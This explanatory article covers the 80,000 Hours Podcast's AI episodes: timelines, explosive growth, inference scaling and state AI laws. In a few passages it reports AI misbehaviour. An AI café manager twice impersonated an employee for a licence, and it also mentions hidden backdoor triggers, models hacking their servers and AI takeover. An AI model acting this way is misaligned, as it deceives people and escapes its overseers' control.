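# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's episodes on AI strategy, forecasting and governance

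## The podcast, its AI interviews and the terms they use

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show that began in 2017. It is produced by 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives free careers advice to people who want their work to do good. The name is roughly the number of hours in a working life. The organisation came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours has ranked the risks from artificial intelligence as its top problem since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025).

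Rob Wiblin has hosted the show from the start and managed it for most of that time. Luisa Rodriguez joined later as a second host, and by August 2026 80,000 Hours also credited Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed. Interviews usually run two to four hours. Each comes with a full transcript in time-stamped chapters, and recent ones also have a written summary called "The interview in a nutshell". Wiblin also makes short solo episodes, such as a 25-minute one on AGI forecasts released on 10 February 2026 (Wiblin and Rodriguez, *80,000 Hours Podcast*).

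Episodes can come out months after they are recorded, so a remark about "current models" may describe models that were already out of date when the episode came out. Wiblin interviewed the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange on 16 January 2026 for *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, which appeared on 31 March. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recorded his interview in October 2025, and it was released in late February 2026.

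The podcast's audience is moderate in size and growing. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 24 interviews and about 129,000 listening hours in 2020, and 45 interviews and about 375,000 hours in 2024. Much of the later growth came from video. YouTube's share of engagement time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025, though the organisation suspects that YouTube viewers pay less attention than audio listeners. It also tells job applicants that staff in government and at leading AI companies regularly cite episodes as useful, but gives no figures for this.

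### How a show about many problems became one about AI

For years the show covered a wide range of subjects, including pandemics, factory farming, global poverty and nuclear war. In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. In a late-2025 post on staffing and strategy, Michelle Hutchinson, who had moved over to run the podcast team, wrote that about 80% of episodes would deal with AI for the foreseeable future. She reasoned that more and more decision-makers have to make choices about AI without any background in the technology, and that the team, after a decade with the subject, could help them.

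In March 2026 Wiblin and Rodriguez still described the show as "unusually in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems". By late April 80,000 Hours had changed the description to "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else".

About a third of the podcast's archive is about AI. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours indexed 277 episodes by topic, with 90 under AI, 63 under AI policy and 20 under forecasting, and many under several headings. AI makes up a much larger share of the recent output. Of the twenty releases between 31 March and 6 August 2026, fifteen are plainly about AI from their titles alone.

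### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Guests define it differently. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, starts from machines that match top human professionals while using only 20 watts, as much as a brain uses. That is much more demanding than matching a typical office worker. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a very large scale, whatever its range of skills. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science. A system might meet one of these definitions but not another, so two forecasters who name different years do not necessarily disagree.

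Timelines are forecasts of when such systems will arrive, usually given as a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours wrote of AGI "by 2030". Early in 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but puts neither above 50%, so its median is after 2030.

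Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it would last. The main argument for a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then improves that research. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow. In March 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued on the show that it could squeeze a century of change into ten years. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, at that speed the Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted just over a day. MacAskill worries that human institutions mostly can't speed up to match technology, which can accelerate almost without limit.

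Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Running a finished model is called inference. Compute matters to governments because it depends on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

### The episodes

The table lists the interviews and solo episodes most directly relevant to forecasts, takeoff and policy. Dates are release dates unless marked as recording dates.

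| Guest | Date | Main claim or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, policy researcher | 2019 | AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and could change warfare as electricity did |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Humanity faces serious risks of permanent catastrophe this century, and AI is the largest |
| Holden Karnofsky, grantmaker | 2021 | This could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI |
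| Tom Davidson, takeoff researcher | 2023 | AI could go from doing a fifth of intellectual work to doing all of it within a few years |
| Lennart Heim, compute researcher | 2023 | Governments can oversee AI through chips, because chips are easier to track than software or ideas |
| Markus Anderljung, policy researcher | 2023 | Governments should set safety standards for the most capable models and check that developers meet them |
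| Holden Karnofsky | 2023 | AIs might take over even if they are no smarter than people |
| Carl Shulman | 2024 | Cheap machine labour would make the economy grow explosively |
| Will MacAskill | March 2025 | AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, and nobody is ready |
| Toby Ord | 2025 | AI companies' graphs of progress hide how much compute each gain costs |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2025 | Dozens of useful safety projects are waiting for someone to do them |
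| Helen Toner | 2025 | The US and Chinese governments barely talk to each other about AI |
| Rob Wiblin, solo | 10 February 2026 | Forecasts of AGI moved closer in early 2025, then further away |
| Sneha Revanur, campaigner | 26 and 28 May 2026 (recording) | State laws build the capacity to regulate AI if Congress does not act |
| Anton Leicht, policy analyst | 19 June 2026 (recording) | Countries without frontier AI need something to bargain with |
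| Rob Wiblin, solo | 4 August 2026 | How forecasts of AGI moved during 2026 |
| Toby Ord | 6 August 2026 | Where forecasts of AGI go wrong |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 2026 | When AGI will arrive, and what companies and governments should do |

Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode at 15 and has spent six years lobbying on AI. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, an ambitious California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It then co-sponsored SB 53, a weaker bill that became law and requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. It also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act. Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing such plans. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, the real gain is that California and New York are building offices that could act quickly if the federal government does not.

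Qureshi objected that the law that passed was weaker, and that alarm about new reasoning models had made Sacramento readier to pass something anyway. Revanur granted much of this, including the loss of a requirement for outside audits, but replied that the vetoed bill had laid the groundwork. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert commission, and its recommendations became the core of SB 53. That link is easy to check, but Encode's share of the credit is harder to judge, and Revanur, who claims it, ran the campaign. The argument about capacity also depends on whether the enforcing offices will get expert staff and enough money, which Revanur raised as an open question.

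Qureshi reports that Revanur isn't worried about the $125 million behind Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI regulation. Revanur argues that money sways elections when voters aren't paying attention to an issue, and that they are now paying attention to AI.

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that countries that build no frontier models will by default get the disruption from AI and few of the benefits. As a near-term remedy, Leicht proposed that these countries trade compute for access. A country would build a large data centre within a year or two, and the AI company using it would promise that country the same models it sells in the United States. The company would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against export limits. Reed objected that the US government could overrule the company. Leicht answered that a government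 willing to let a model be sold across its whole home market can't be very worried about the model's security, so an ordinary commercial promise should hold, but accepted that access to the most sensitive systems would also require shared security standards. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Leicht admits that no existing deal contains such a promise of access.

The alternative is for allied countries to build a frontier model together. Reed gives Leicht's estimate of the cost as roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht calls these figures educated guesses. A group of rich democracies could afford it, but they would also need about three million top-end Nvidia chips and, at the start, American coding agents. Washington could withhold both. Leicht expects the project won't happen.

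### Money, careers and guests

80,000 Hours has an interest in listeners taking AI risk seriously, because it helps people find jobs addressing that risk. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* offers free advice and job listings, and the podcast is part of the same effort. Hutchinson's evidence of the show's success included a 2023 survey of what had drawn people to work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% cited the podcast.

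Open Philanthropy, which ran that survey, is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. It is now called Coefficient Giving, as GiveWell notes, and its money comes mostly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Our donors*, a page by 80,000 Hours, reports that the organisation had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud over the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, gave between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. He has also been a guest on the podcast.

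Several guests have ties to the same funder or to AI companies. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was working at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by the time of the 2025 interview. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy when Wiblin interviewed her in 2023. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, have also been guests. These ties are public, but a listener may have to look for them. The notes to Moulange's episode disclose his secondment to the UK government, which began after recording, and the notes to Cotra's episode in the AI compilation name both her old employer and her new one. The hosts' spoken introductions to Revanur and Leicht describe the guests' work but don't mention who pays for it.

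A broader complaint concerns the movement behind the show. In September 2026 the writers Ed Zitron, Adam Becker and Cal Newport (a past guest) argued that effective altruists drive the talk of AI catastrophe. Reason's *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026), an episode of the libertarian magazine's *Freed Up* podcast, discussed a blunter version. The charge partly fits this show. 80,000 Hours says that effective altruism deeply informs its values, and in a 2024 survey of people in the movement, 59% said the organisation was important in getting them involved. The charge is much weaker as a description of the whole debate, since Yoshua Bengio, a guest in May 2026, came to the subject from a long career in academic machine learning. An argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound, but agreement among guests who share a movement, and sometimes a funder, should count for less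 than the same agreement among unconnected people.

The show has interviewed sceptics. The economists Robin Hanson, Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have been guests, though their interviews were mostly about other topics. The roboticist Ken Goldberg explained why useful household robots are taking so long. Dean Ball is wary of AI regulation, Shah's episode was advertised as covering disagreements with "doomers", and Ord has cast doubt on the companies' own graphs. Wiblin also argues the other side himself. Six chapter titles in the first Shulman interview begin with the word "Objection".

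Some regular listeners still find the range too narrow. One commenter on Hutchinson's post called the show "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important", and others said they had stopped recommending it. A team member replied that they had been worrying about the same thing and would take it into account in planning for 2026. Another commenter proposed inviting François Chollet, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, who doubt that today's language models lead to AGI. None of the four was in the show's index of guests in July 2026.

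## Carl Shulman on the economy and government after AGI

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the first half of a two-part interview released in June and July 2024, Shulman and Rob Wiblin discuss what would happen if computers could do a top professional's work on about 20 watts, the power the human brain uses. The conversation took place some time before its release, since Shulman calls President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "recent".

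At an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost $0.002 an hour. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, over 50,000 times as much. Wiblin points out that someone also has to build the chips. But the early part of the argument doesn't depend on matching the brain's efficiency. Shulman puts Nvidia's H100 chip close to a brain in computing power, though not in memory. The chip draws up to 700 watts, which costs only seven cents an hour, but software that can do the work is still missing.

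The 20 watts matter more for how large a machine economy could eventually get. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5% to 10% of that would give each living person about a million watts, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100. A brain-equivalent working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour would do $876,000 worth of work, so 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion of skilled labour per person per year. Both figures use today's prices, so they aren't forecasts of income. Shulman expects a lawyer's time to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast.

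### From cheap thinking to factories that copy themselves

Cheap AI workers would go first to the jobs that pay most, such as AI research, engineering and management. They would also improve robots, which in Shulman's view mainly lack good control software. Until there were enough robots, people would do physical work for the AIs. After that, human labour would no longer limit growth. A new factory is worth little today if nobody can staff it, but if factories also make the workers, output can grow as fast as the whole industrial system can copy itself.

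Shulman uses several benchmarks to estimate how long one copy would take. The table gives them beside today's growth rate.

| Benchmark | Time |
|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria double in number | 12 hours |
| Duckweed doubles | A couple of days |
| A worker on $100 an hour earns the price of a $30,000 H100 | 300 hours |
| The best-placed thin-film solar panels repay the energy used to make them | About eight months |
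| A company growing 30% to 50% a year, as Tesla and Amazon did, doubles | 1.7 to 2.6 years |
| The world economy doubles | About 15 years |

Shulman says the chip figure is too optimistic for an economy that is growing quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and factories and equipment worth about $100 billion. Chips would cost far more if one year's sales had to cover all of that investment. He answers that the gap between chip prices and wages is wide enough to absorb the increase.

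He gets the doubling time for energy down to about one month by assuming another tenfold improvement in solar technology. That assumption isn't absurd, since panels cost $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 now. He expects the economy as a whole to double in well under a year. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. He thinks this kind of transition will more likely than not happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years.

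Waste heat would eventually stop growth on Earth and push industry into space. Long before then, a country with a year's lead could use its robots to claim the oceans and the asteroids, and its rivals might never catch up, even with the same technology.

Shulman worries less about unemployment, because some governments already spend half of GDP, and the same share of an economy hundreds of times larger would make everyone rich. Wiblin asks why people would keep the power to vote for their share once the state no longer needs them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Shulman thinks the push for redistribution would be overwhelming in democracies. He concedes that things could go very badly in dictatorships, where rulers would no longer depend on their citizens for anything.

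### Wiblin's objections

One objection to forecasts of AGI within a decade or two is that growth should arguably be picking up already, but it has been flat or falling for fifty years. Shulman replies that computers have so far done only a narrow range of tasks. Doubling the workforce roughly doubles output, whereas doubling the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. This explains the past well, but it also implies that growth will stay ordinary until quite late, so ordinary growth is hardly evidence against the theory. The one-fifth figure is a better indicator, since Shulman expects it to rise to one or more as AI takes on more kinds of work.

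Wiblin then points out that complicated organisms reproduce slowly. Bacteria can reproduce in hours, but a human population grows by at most about 4% a year, and an economy that makes computer chips is more like a human than a bacterium. Shulman replies that wild animals spend most of their energy finding food, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks. He adds that humans have to learn everything from scratch, while a trained AI can be copied whole.

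The second answer is strong, but the evidence on physical machinery is weaker, because duckweed doesn't need lithography machines or a global supply chain. Wiblin suspects that fast-growing companies mostly absorb people and equipment from the rest of the economy. Shulman replies that Tesla and Amazon did build factories and warehouses, and that Tesla became a large part of world demand for its kind of battery. But those companies took around two years to double, far longer than a month. Shulman accepts that if manufacturing were already near its technical limits, doubling might take one, two or four years. His broad conclusion would hold across much of that range, since an economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, still above the 30% that Tom Davidson, the takeoff researcher, uses to define explosive growth.

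Intelligence may also have declining returns. A trillion times more computing might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic. Shulman says that his argument needs very large numbers of machines as good as the best humans, and barely depends on superhuman intelligence. This reply defends his claim that a machine workforce could expand industry, but it only partly defends the one-month doubling time, which depends on large improvements in solar panels, robots and factories. If such inventions get harder to find faster than the number of researchers increases, growth could be explosive by historical standards and still much slower than Shulman expects.

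Shulman partly agrees with a final objection, that people might refuse such fast growth because they care more about safety as they get richer and, after a few doublings, would have a great deal to lose. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would not grow as fast as possible, and says that even an enthusiast for growth might prefer the economy to double every year rather than every month. But he doubts that countries would hold back much more than that, because each would fear the others' growth. Local opposition of the kind that blocks housing wouldn't prevent the growth either, since one permissive country, such as the United Arab Emirates, could host the factories and make its citizens vastly richer.

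This is his weakest reply, since it depends on a guess about politics. Will MacAskill, who accepts most of Shulman's picture, considers social resistance the strongest reason to expect a delay. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he notes that countries have refused to clone humans even though no world government forbids it, and that after a global outcry, China jailed the scientist who had edited the genes of twin girls. But neither technology would have let one country overwhelm another, and that prospect is the incentive Shulman has in mind.

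### What economists doubt

Shulman says most economists think explosive growth is very unlikely. Their main argument is the Baumol effect. When one part of an economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheap, and the parts that haven't improved take up a growing share of spending. Farming, for example, was once most of the economy and is now a small part of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which is on the episode's reading list, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this to AI and argue that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

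Shulman asks what that essential thing would be. When economists name management, marketing or entrepreneurship, he says, they are denying the premise, because an AI that can do everything people do can do those jobs too. Some things would stay scarce, such as the original Mona Lisa. But if they make up 1% of spending now, then by the time they reached 99%, everything else would be abundant and people would be far richer. Farming shrank in this way, and incomes still rose enormously. He also cites a review by two researchers at Epoch, an AI forecasting group, who found it hard to prevent explosive growth in standard models without implausible assumptions about what people want.

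That refutes the claim that a bottleneck must prevent a large rise in output, but it doesn't show that the rise would be quick. Shulman's best candidate for a real bottleneck is time. Nobody can watch 80 years of human brain development in a month, and some experiments or industrial processes might be similarly hard to speed up. He thinks parallel experiments and better simulations would avoid most of these delays. He says he has found no example that would stop fast growth, and he invites listeners to propose one.

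A cruder version of the objection is that nobody will ever build robots dexterous enough for physical work. Shulman answers that robots have kept improving, and that physical limits and the abilities of living bodies both suggest they can improve much further. Even without robots, he thinks, AI that directed human workers "would allow for an enormous economic expansion", because most wages today don't pay for lifting and moving things. But the supply of human manual labor would then limit growth again, so the repeated doublings depend on robots. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman expects that good enough software would let one replace several factory workers. If so, robots could pay for themselves quickly, but that software didn't exist when he spoke.

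### How AI research could feed on itself

The industrial growth Shulman describes begins once AI can already do skilled work. Tom Davidson studied the step before that. In May 2023, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* (Rodriguez, Harris and Wiblin, 2023) published his median forecast of three years from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

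Shulman expects AI research to be among the first jobs automated. According to 80,000 Hours' excerpts, he reasons that AI researchers understand their own work best, that much of it is writing code, for which there is plenty of training data, and that doubling the output of an engineer who earns $500,000 a year is very profitable. So when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in general, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research, and progress would be speeding up before AI had much effect on most of the economy.

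In the scenario that worries Shulman most, AI first makes researchers about five times as productive and soon replaces them. The computers that trained the system could then run 100 million copies of it, all looking for further improvements. He told Rodriguez that a 1,000-fold improvement in a single year would be a "conservative default" unless people deliberately slowed down.

Research also needs experiments, though, and those need equipment or computing power. Davidson replies that a billion AIs short of laboratory time would use it far better than people do, planning every detail to learn as much as possible from each run. The supply of equipment and computing power would still limit their research.

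In an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2025, MacAskill said that Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, now gave only even odds that better software alone would keep the process going. The outcome depends on how much extra research effort improves the software. If doubling the effort more than doubles the software's quality, each round of improvement is larger than the last and progress accelerates. If doubling the effort yields only 1.5 times the quality, the next round yields about 1.27 times and the one after that 1.15. The gains shrink towards nothing, and the software ends up about 2.7 times as good as it started. Even if the process did take off, Davidson roughly guessed that efficiency would rise 1,000-fold, comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, before progress ran out. Toby Ord also has doubts about the explosion.

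MacAskill distinguishes three explosions, which would probably happen in this order. In the software explosion, AI writes better algorithms, which developers can install everywhere at once. In the technological explosion, AI designs better chips, which factories have to make. In the industrial explosion, AI and robots also build the factories, so the number of chips multiplies.

His "century in a decade" doesn't depend on any of these loops. Human research effort grows by 4% or 5% a year, while the efficiency of AI algorithms was improving about tenfold a year when he spoke. Once AI did most of the research, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI's pace. But this applies best to fields like mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. MacAskill expects drug trials and long studies of diet to remain slow.

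He considers the industrial explosion the most likely of the three and the one with the highest ceiling. It also worries him because authoritarian governments can force people to save, invest the savings in more factories and ignore environmental rules. But he takes the case for very fast industrial growth from Shulman, including the fruit fly example, so his agreement adds little independent support.

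### AI advisers in government

Part two is about politics, where most of the work is also mental. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which did more than $10 trillion of damage. If such a disaster has even a 1% chance of happening each year, preventing it is worth up to $100 billion a year, and no government spent close to that.

He then asks what a trusted AI adviser would have changed at each stage of the pandemic. Officials in Wuhan had reason to play down early cases. An adviser could have warned their superiors about the damage a cover-up might do, and given junior officials an excuse for reporting bad news. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control blocked other laboratories' tests while its own was faulty and late. An adviser could have told the president about this, and listed which people and rules were delaying the vaccine trials. Shulman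 thinks that spending ten times as much on vaccines would still have been a bargain. A politician who ignored public advice to spend that much would have looked much worse when things went wrong.

Wiblin objects that some questions may be unanswerable, that people already distrust experts, and that politics is about power. For example, an opposition party could ask its own adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answers that some people forecast better than others, so there is something to learn. Leaders could also act on good advice without convincing everyone. And if even 5% of voters used honest AI to judge who had made them better off, they could swing elections.

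The first two answers are good. The reply about power relies on a convenient example, since Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election and the public needed one quickly. When a leader's interests differ from the public's, a better adviser helps the leader pursue the wrong goals more effectively. Shulman sees this danger in dictatorships, where a ruling party might use AI to make its officials as loyal as possible and end up with successors who believe its propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

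Much depends on whether rivals can trust the same AI advice. Shulman proposes that opposing parties each train a model purely to predict events correctly, then examine its inner workings to find which claims it represents as true. If the models agree, a voter who understands none of the engineering has some reason to believe them, just as people can trust geology more because scientists of every religion reach the same conclusions. However, the models would have few independent recessions or wars to learn from, because history has happened only once. Nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger that would make a model serve someone else, just as governments can't find every such flaw in Microsoft Windows.

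Once machines make up the army and police, their loyalty becomes critical, because a coup would no longer need the cooperation of human soldiers. Shulman wants these machines to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal reprogramming, under rules that need a supermajority to set or change. He would also consider more frequent elections, because at the pace of change he expects, a fixed term could be like electing a British prime minister in 1800 and keeping them in office until today.

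### Why Shulman would rather pause late

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Shulman says he would not have supported it, although he would have supported a later statement that AI could cause human extinction. He thinks a pause would do the most good when AI is close to automating AI research. Without a pause at that stage, safety researchers might have two months to do work that needs six, on systems capable of hacking the servers they run on. The dangers would also be clearer by then, and governments more willing to act.

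An early pause could even do harm. If only the most worried companies or countries stop, the less worried ones can catch up or pull ahead. The same objection applies to Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model. Shulman would rather the leader had a big enough lead to spend six or twelve months on safety. Wiblin adds that a pause annoys people who don't share the concern, so campaigners might get more safety for the same political effort by asking for something else. Shulman agrees, and suggests more alignment research and government supervision of the companies. He is much more supportive of a binding agreement among all the great powers.

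The argument is persuasive about when a pause would be most valuable, but waiting is risky if nobody has prepared. Shulman says in part one that governments would need years to set up chip tracking, negotiate treaties and work out enforcement, while AI software might by then be doubling in capability every month. His case for a late pause therefore also supports preparing for one years ahead. Davidson argued similarly in 2023 that if six months is enough to make an AI 10 or 100 times as smart, no company will feel safe slowing down unless it can check, almost weekly, that its rivals are slowing down too.

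## Toby Ord, Rob Wiblin and Daniel Kokotajlo on when AGI will arrive

Shulman's and Davidson's feedback loops start only when AI can do much of an AI researcher's job. How soon that happens depends partly on how much better AI gets when companies spend more on it. In May 2025 Toby Ord argued on the show that the returns on this spending were worse than most people realised.

A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text. Researchers measure its error on text it hasn't seen, and they have found that this error falls steadily as training compute rises. They call such patterns scaling laws, and people like Dario Amodei concluded from them that bigger models were the way forward. Ord points out in the 80,000 Hours transcript that, by these laws, halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute.

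Error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about -0.05. Ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error, and the 70-fold increase between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have removed about 19%. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute, and halving it twice takes about a trillion times.

Yet Ord acknowledges that GPT-3 felt far better than GPT-2. Nobody knew in advance how much more useful a small drop in error would make the model, and the gain turned out to be large. So the million-fold figure is little help in predicting how capable the next model will be, though it is more help in predicting its cost. Ord thinks the pioneers of scaling saw that an experiment far too expensive for any university was affordable for a company. But if each tenfold increase in training compute brings in only five times the revenue, investors may eventually stop paying for the next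 one.

### Paying for every answer

By the time Ord spoke, the press had reported that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which used ten times the compute of GPT-4. Companies were turning to inference scaling, which means letting a model think for longer each time someone uses it. Ord compares training to an employee's education, which a company pays for once, and inference to the hours the employee spends on a task, which it pays for every time.

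Ord assumes each GPT generation needs about 100 times the compute of the last. If a company got GPT-6 abilities by having a model think for longer, instead of training two more generations, every answer would cost 10,000 times as much. AI labour that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000, and few employers would notice that it existed. Wiblin found this rather reassuring. If costs fell tenfold a year, anyone willing to pay $10,000 an hour could study a system three years before it cost $10. Ord suggested spending $6 million to demonstrate superhuman AI to the UN General Assembly for six hours. But he warned that costs will stop falling at some point, perhaps while such a system is still too expensive for most tasks.

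His main example is o3, an OpenAI model that solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, up from about 20% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had also given o3 roughly a thousand times as much compute. o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a single puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. OpenAI's graph was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1.

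OpenAI had just added a $200-a-month subscription, and Ord inferred that $20 a month would no longer buy anyone the best AI in the world. He worried most about a company, or its government, privately running a model with a million times the usual thinking time. Most rules covered only released models, so he wanted companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

Inference scaling also undermines rules that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Ord says such rules regulate the model itself, when the danger may now lie in how someone uses it. One person running a model for a million times its normal thinking time uses about as much compute as a million ordinary users, so a regulator who watches total compute could miss that use. Companies can also spread inference across many data centres, which is hard to do with training. Ord doubts that anyone can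 rescue the compute thresholds, but he thinks governments could still have some control by knowing where the chips are and making cloud companies check their customers.

The worry about access looks weaker now, because although the rich may always get the newest abilities first, they may not have any particular ability to themselves for long. OpenAI's puzzle score cost about $4,500 per question in late 2024, and a year later the company matched it for $11. That 400-fold fall was far faster than the tenfold fall Wiblin had assumed.

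Ord also described how extra thinking could speed up progress. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible games to find better moves, then trained itself to play those moves without searching, and repeated this more than a thousand times. If a similar method worked for general reasoning, a company would again pay only once, and progress could be explosive. Ord gave that exact method perhaps a 10% chance of working, and something like it a substantial chance. The slowdown in training therefore widened his range of dates in both directions. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at maybe a quarter, using the companies' own demanding definitions.

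### Forecasts move out, then back

At the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. A year later, they expected it in November 2033. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) attributed the change mostly to disappointment with reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Companies had trained them on maths and code, where a computer can check the answer. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs like booking a flight, but it mostly didn't.

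Drawing on Ord's work, Wiblin also said that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking. Models could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips for them to spend ten or a hundred minutes on everyday questions. More training of the same kind also looked likely to need a lot of compute. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this teaches it about a millionth as much per unit of compute as the earlier method of predicting the next word.

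Wiblin wasn't sure of this explanation. Every method the companies had scaled up had eventually run into diminishing returns, and each time they had found another. In that January recording he said he would be "pretty shocked" if companies fully automated AI research in 2027, but that 2029 or 2030 began to feel plausible.

Opinion had already shifted by the time the episode came out. In December 2025 programmers had started reporting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish large projects by itself. Wiblin (2026) admitted in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the earlier episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

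Much of the new optimism came from a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It shows the time horizon, which is the time a human professional needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. Until mid-2024 the horizon doubled every seven months, and since then it has doubled every four, which raised annual growth from a little over threefold to eightfold. By July the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks hard enough to measure them properly.

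Wiblin gives four reasons for caution:

- The tasks are cleanly specified programming, security and machine-learning problems, which are probably what AI does best.
- Programming is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what researchers spend their time on.
- The people in the comparison had never seen the code before. Someone who worked on it every day might need a tenth of the time.
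- Success half the time isn't enough to replace staff. By METR's rule of thumb, models always complete about a third of the tasks at that level, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest.

The third point matters less than it seems, because if the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold correction delays any given level by about 13 months. Reliability could matter much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time at some easily checked software tasks that need little invention but take people years or even decades. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of only hours or days. Longer horizons in programming also don't show how good AI is at other work.

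Wiblin took back part of his January argument. A Redwood analysis of METR's tasks found that the cost of having an AI complete one had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew. Models were thinking hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years earlier, mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs, which take people longer too. Wiblin now recalls saying that longer thinking might explain "more than half" of the gains, but he had said more than two-thirds. Redwood's finding undercuts his conclusion that AI was on its way to costing more than the people it replaced, but it doesn't refute either figure. At 3%, a company could let a model think about 30 times longer and still pay no more than it would pay a person, though Wiblin notes that the gain would come only once.

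Ord's suspicion that larger training runs had stopped producing much improvement also looks wrong now. Claude Mythos, which Wiblin says may be five times the size of Anthropic's previous models, brought six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's own index. Progress then returned to its old rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Two data points are weak evidence, but they are roughly what one would expect if scaling still works and AI isn't yet greatly speeding up its own development.

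The worst news for anyone expecting AGI soon came from a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put a model in charge. The model hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and got through Swedish bureaucracy. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and twice impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the result isn't damning, but Wiblin says nobody has a good way to tell whether AI is catching up on this sort of work or falling further behind.

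Overall, he brought his forecast forward by about a year. He would now be shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2026, but he can imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028. He still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

### Ord's 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2028

Wiblin interviewed Ord again on 2 July 2026. Later that month Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose team wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence ends in disaster. Ord's median was 2038 and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028, but they were forecasting different things.

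| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
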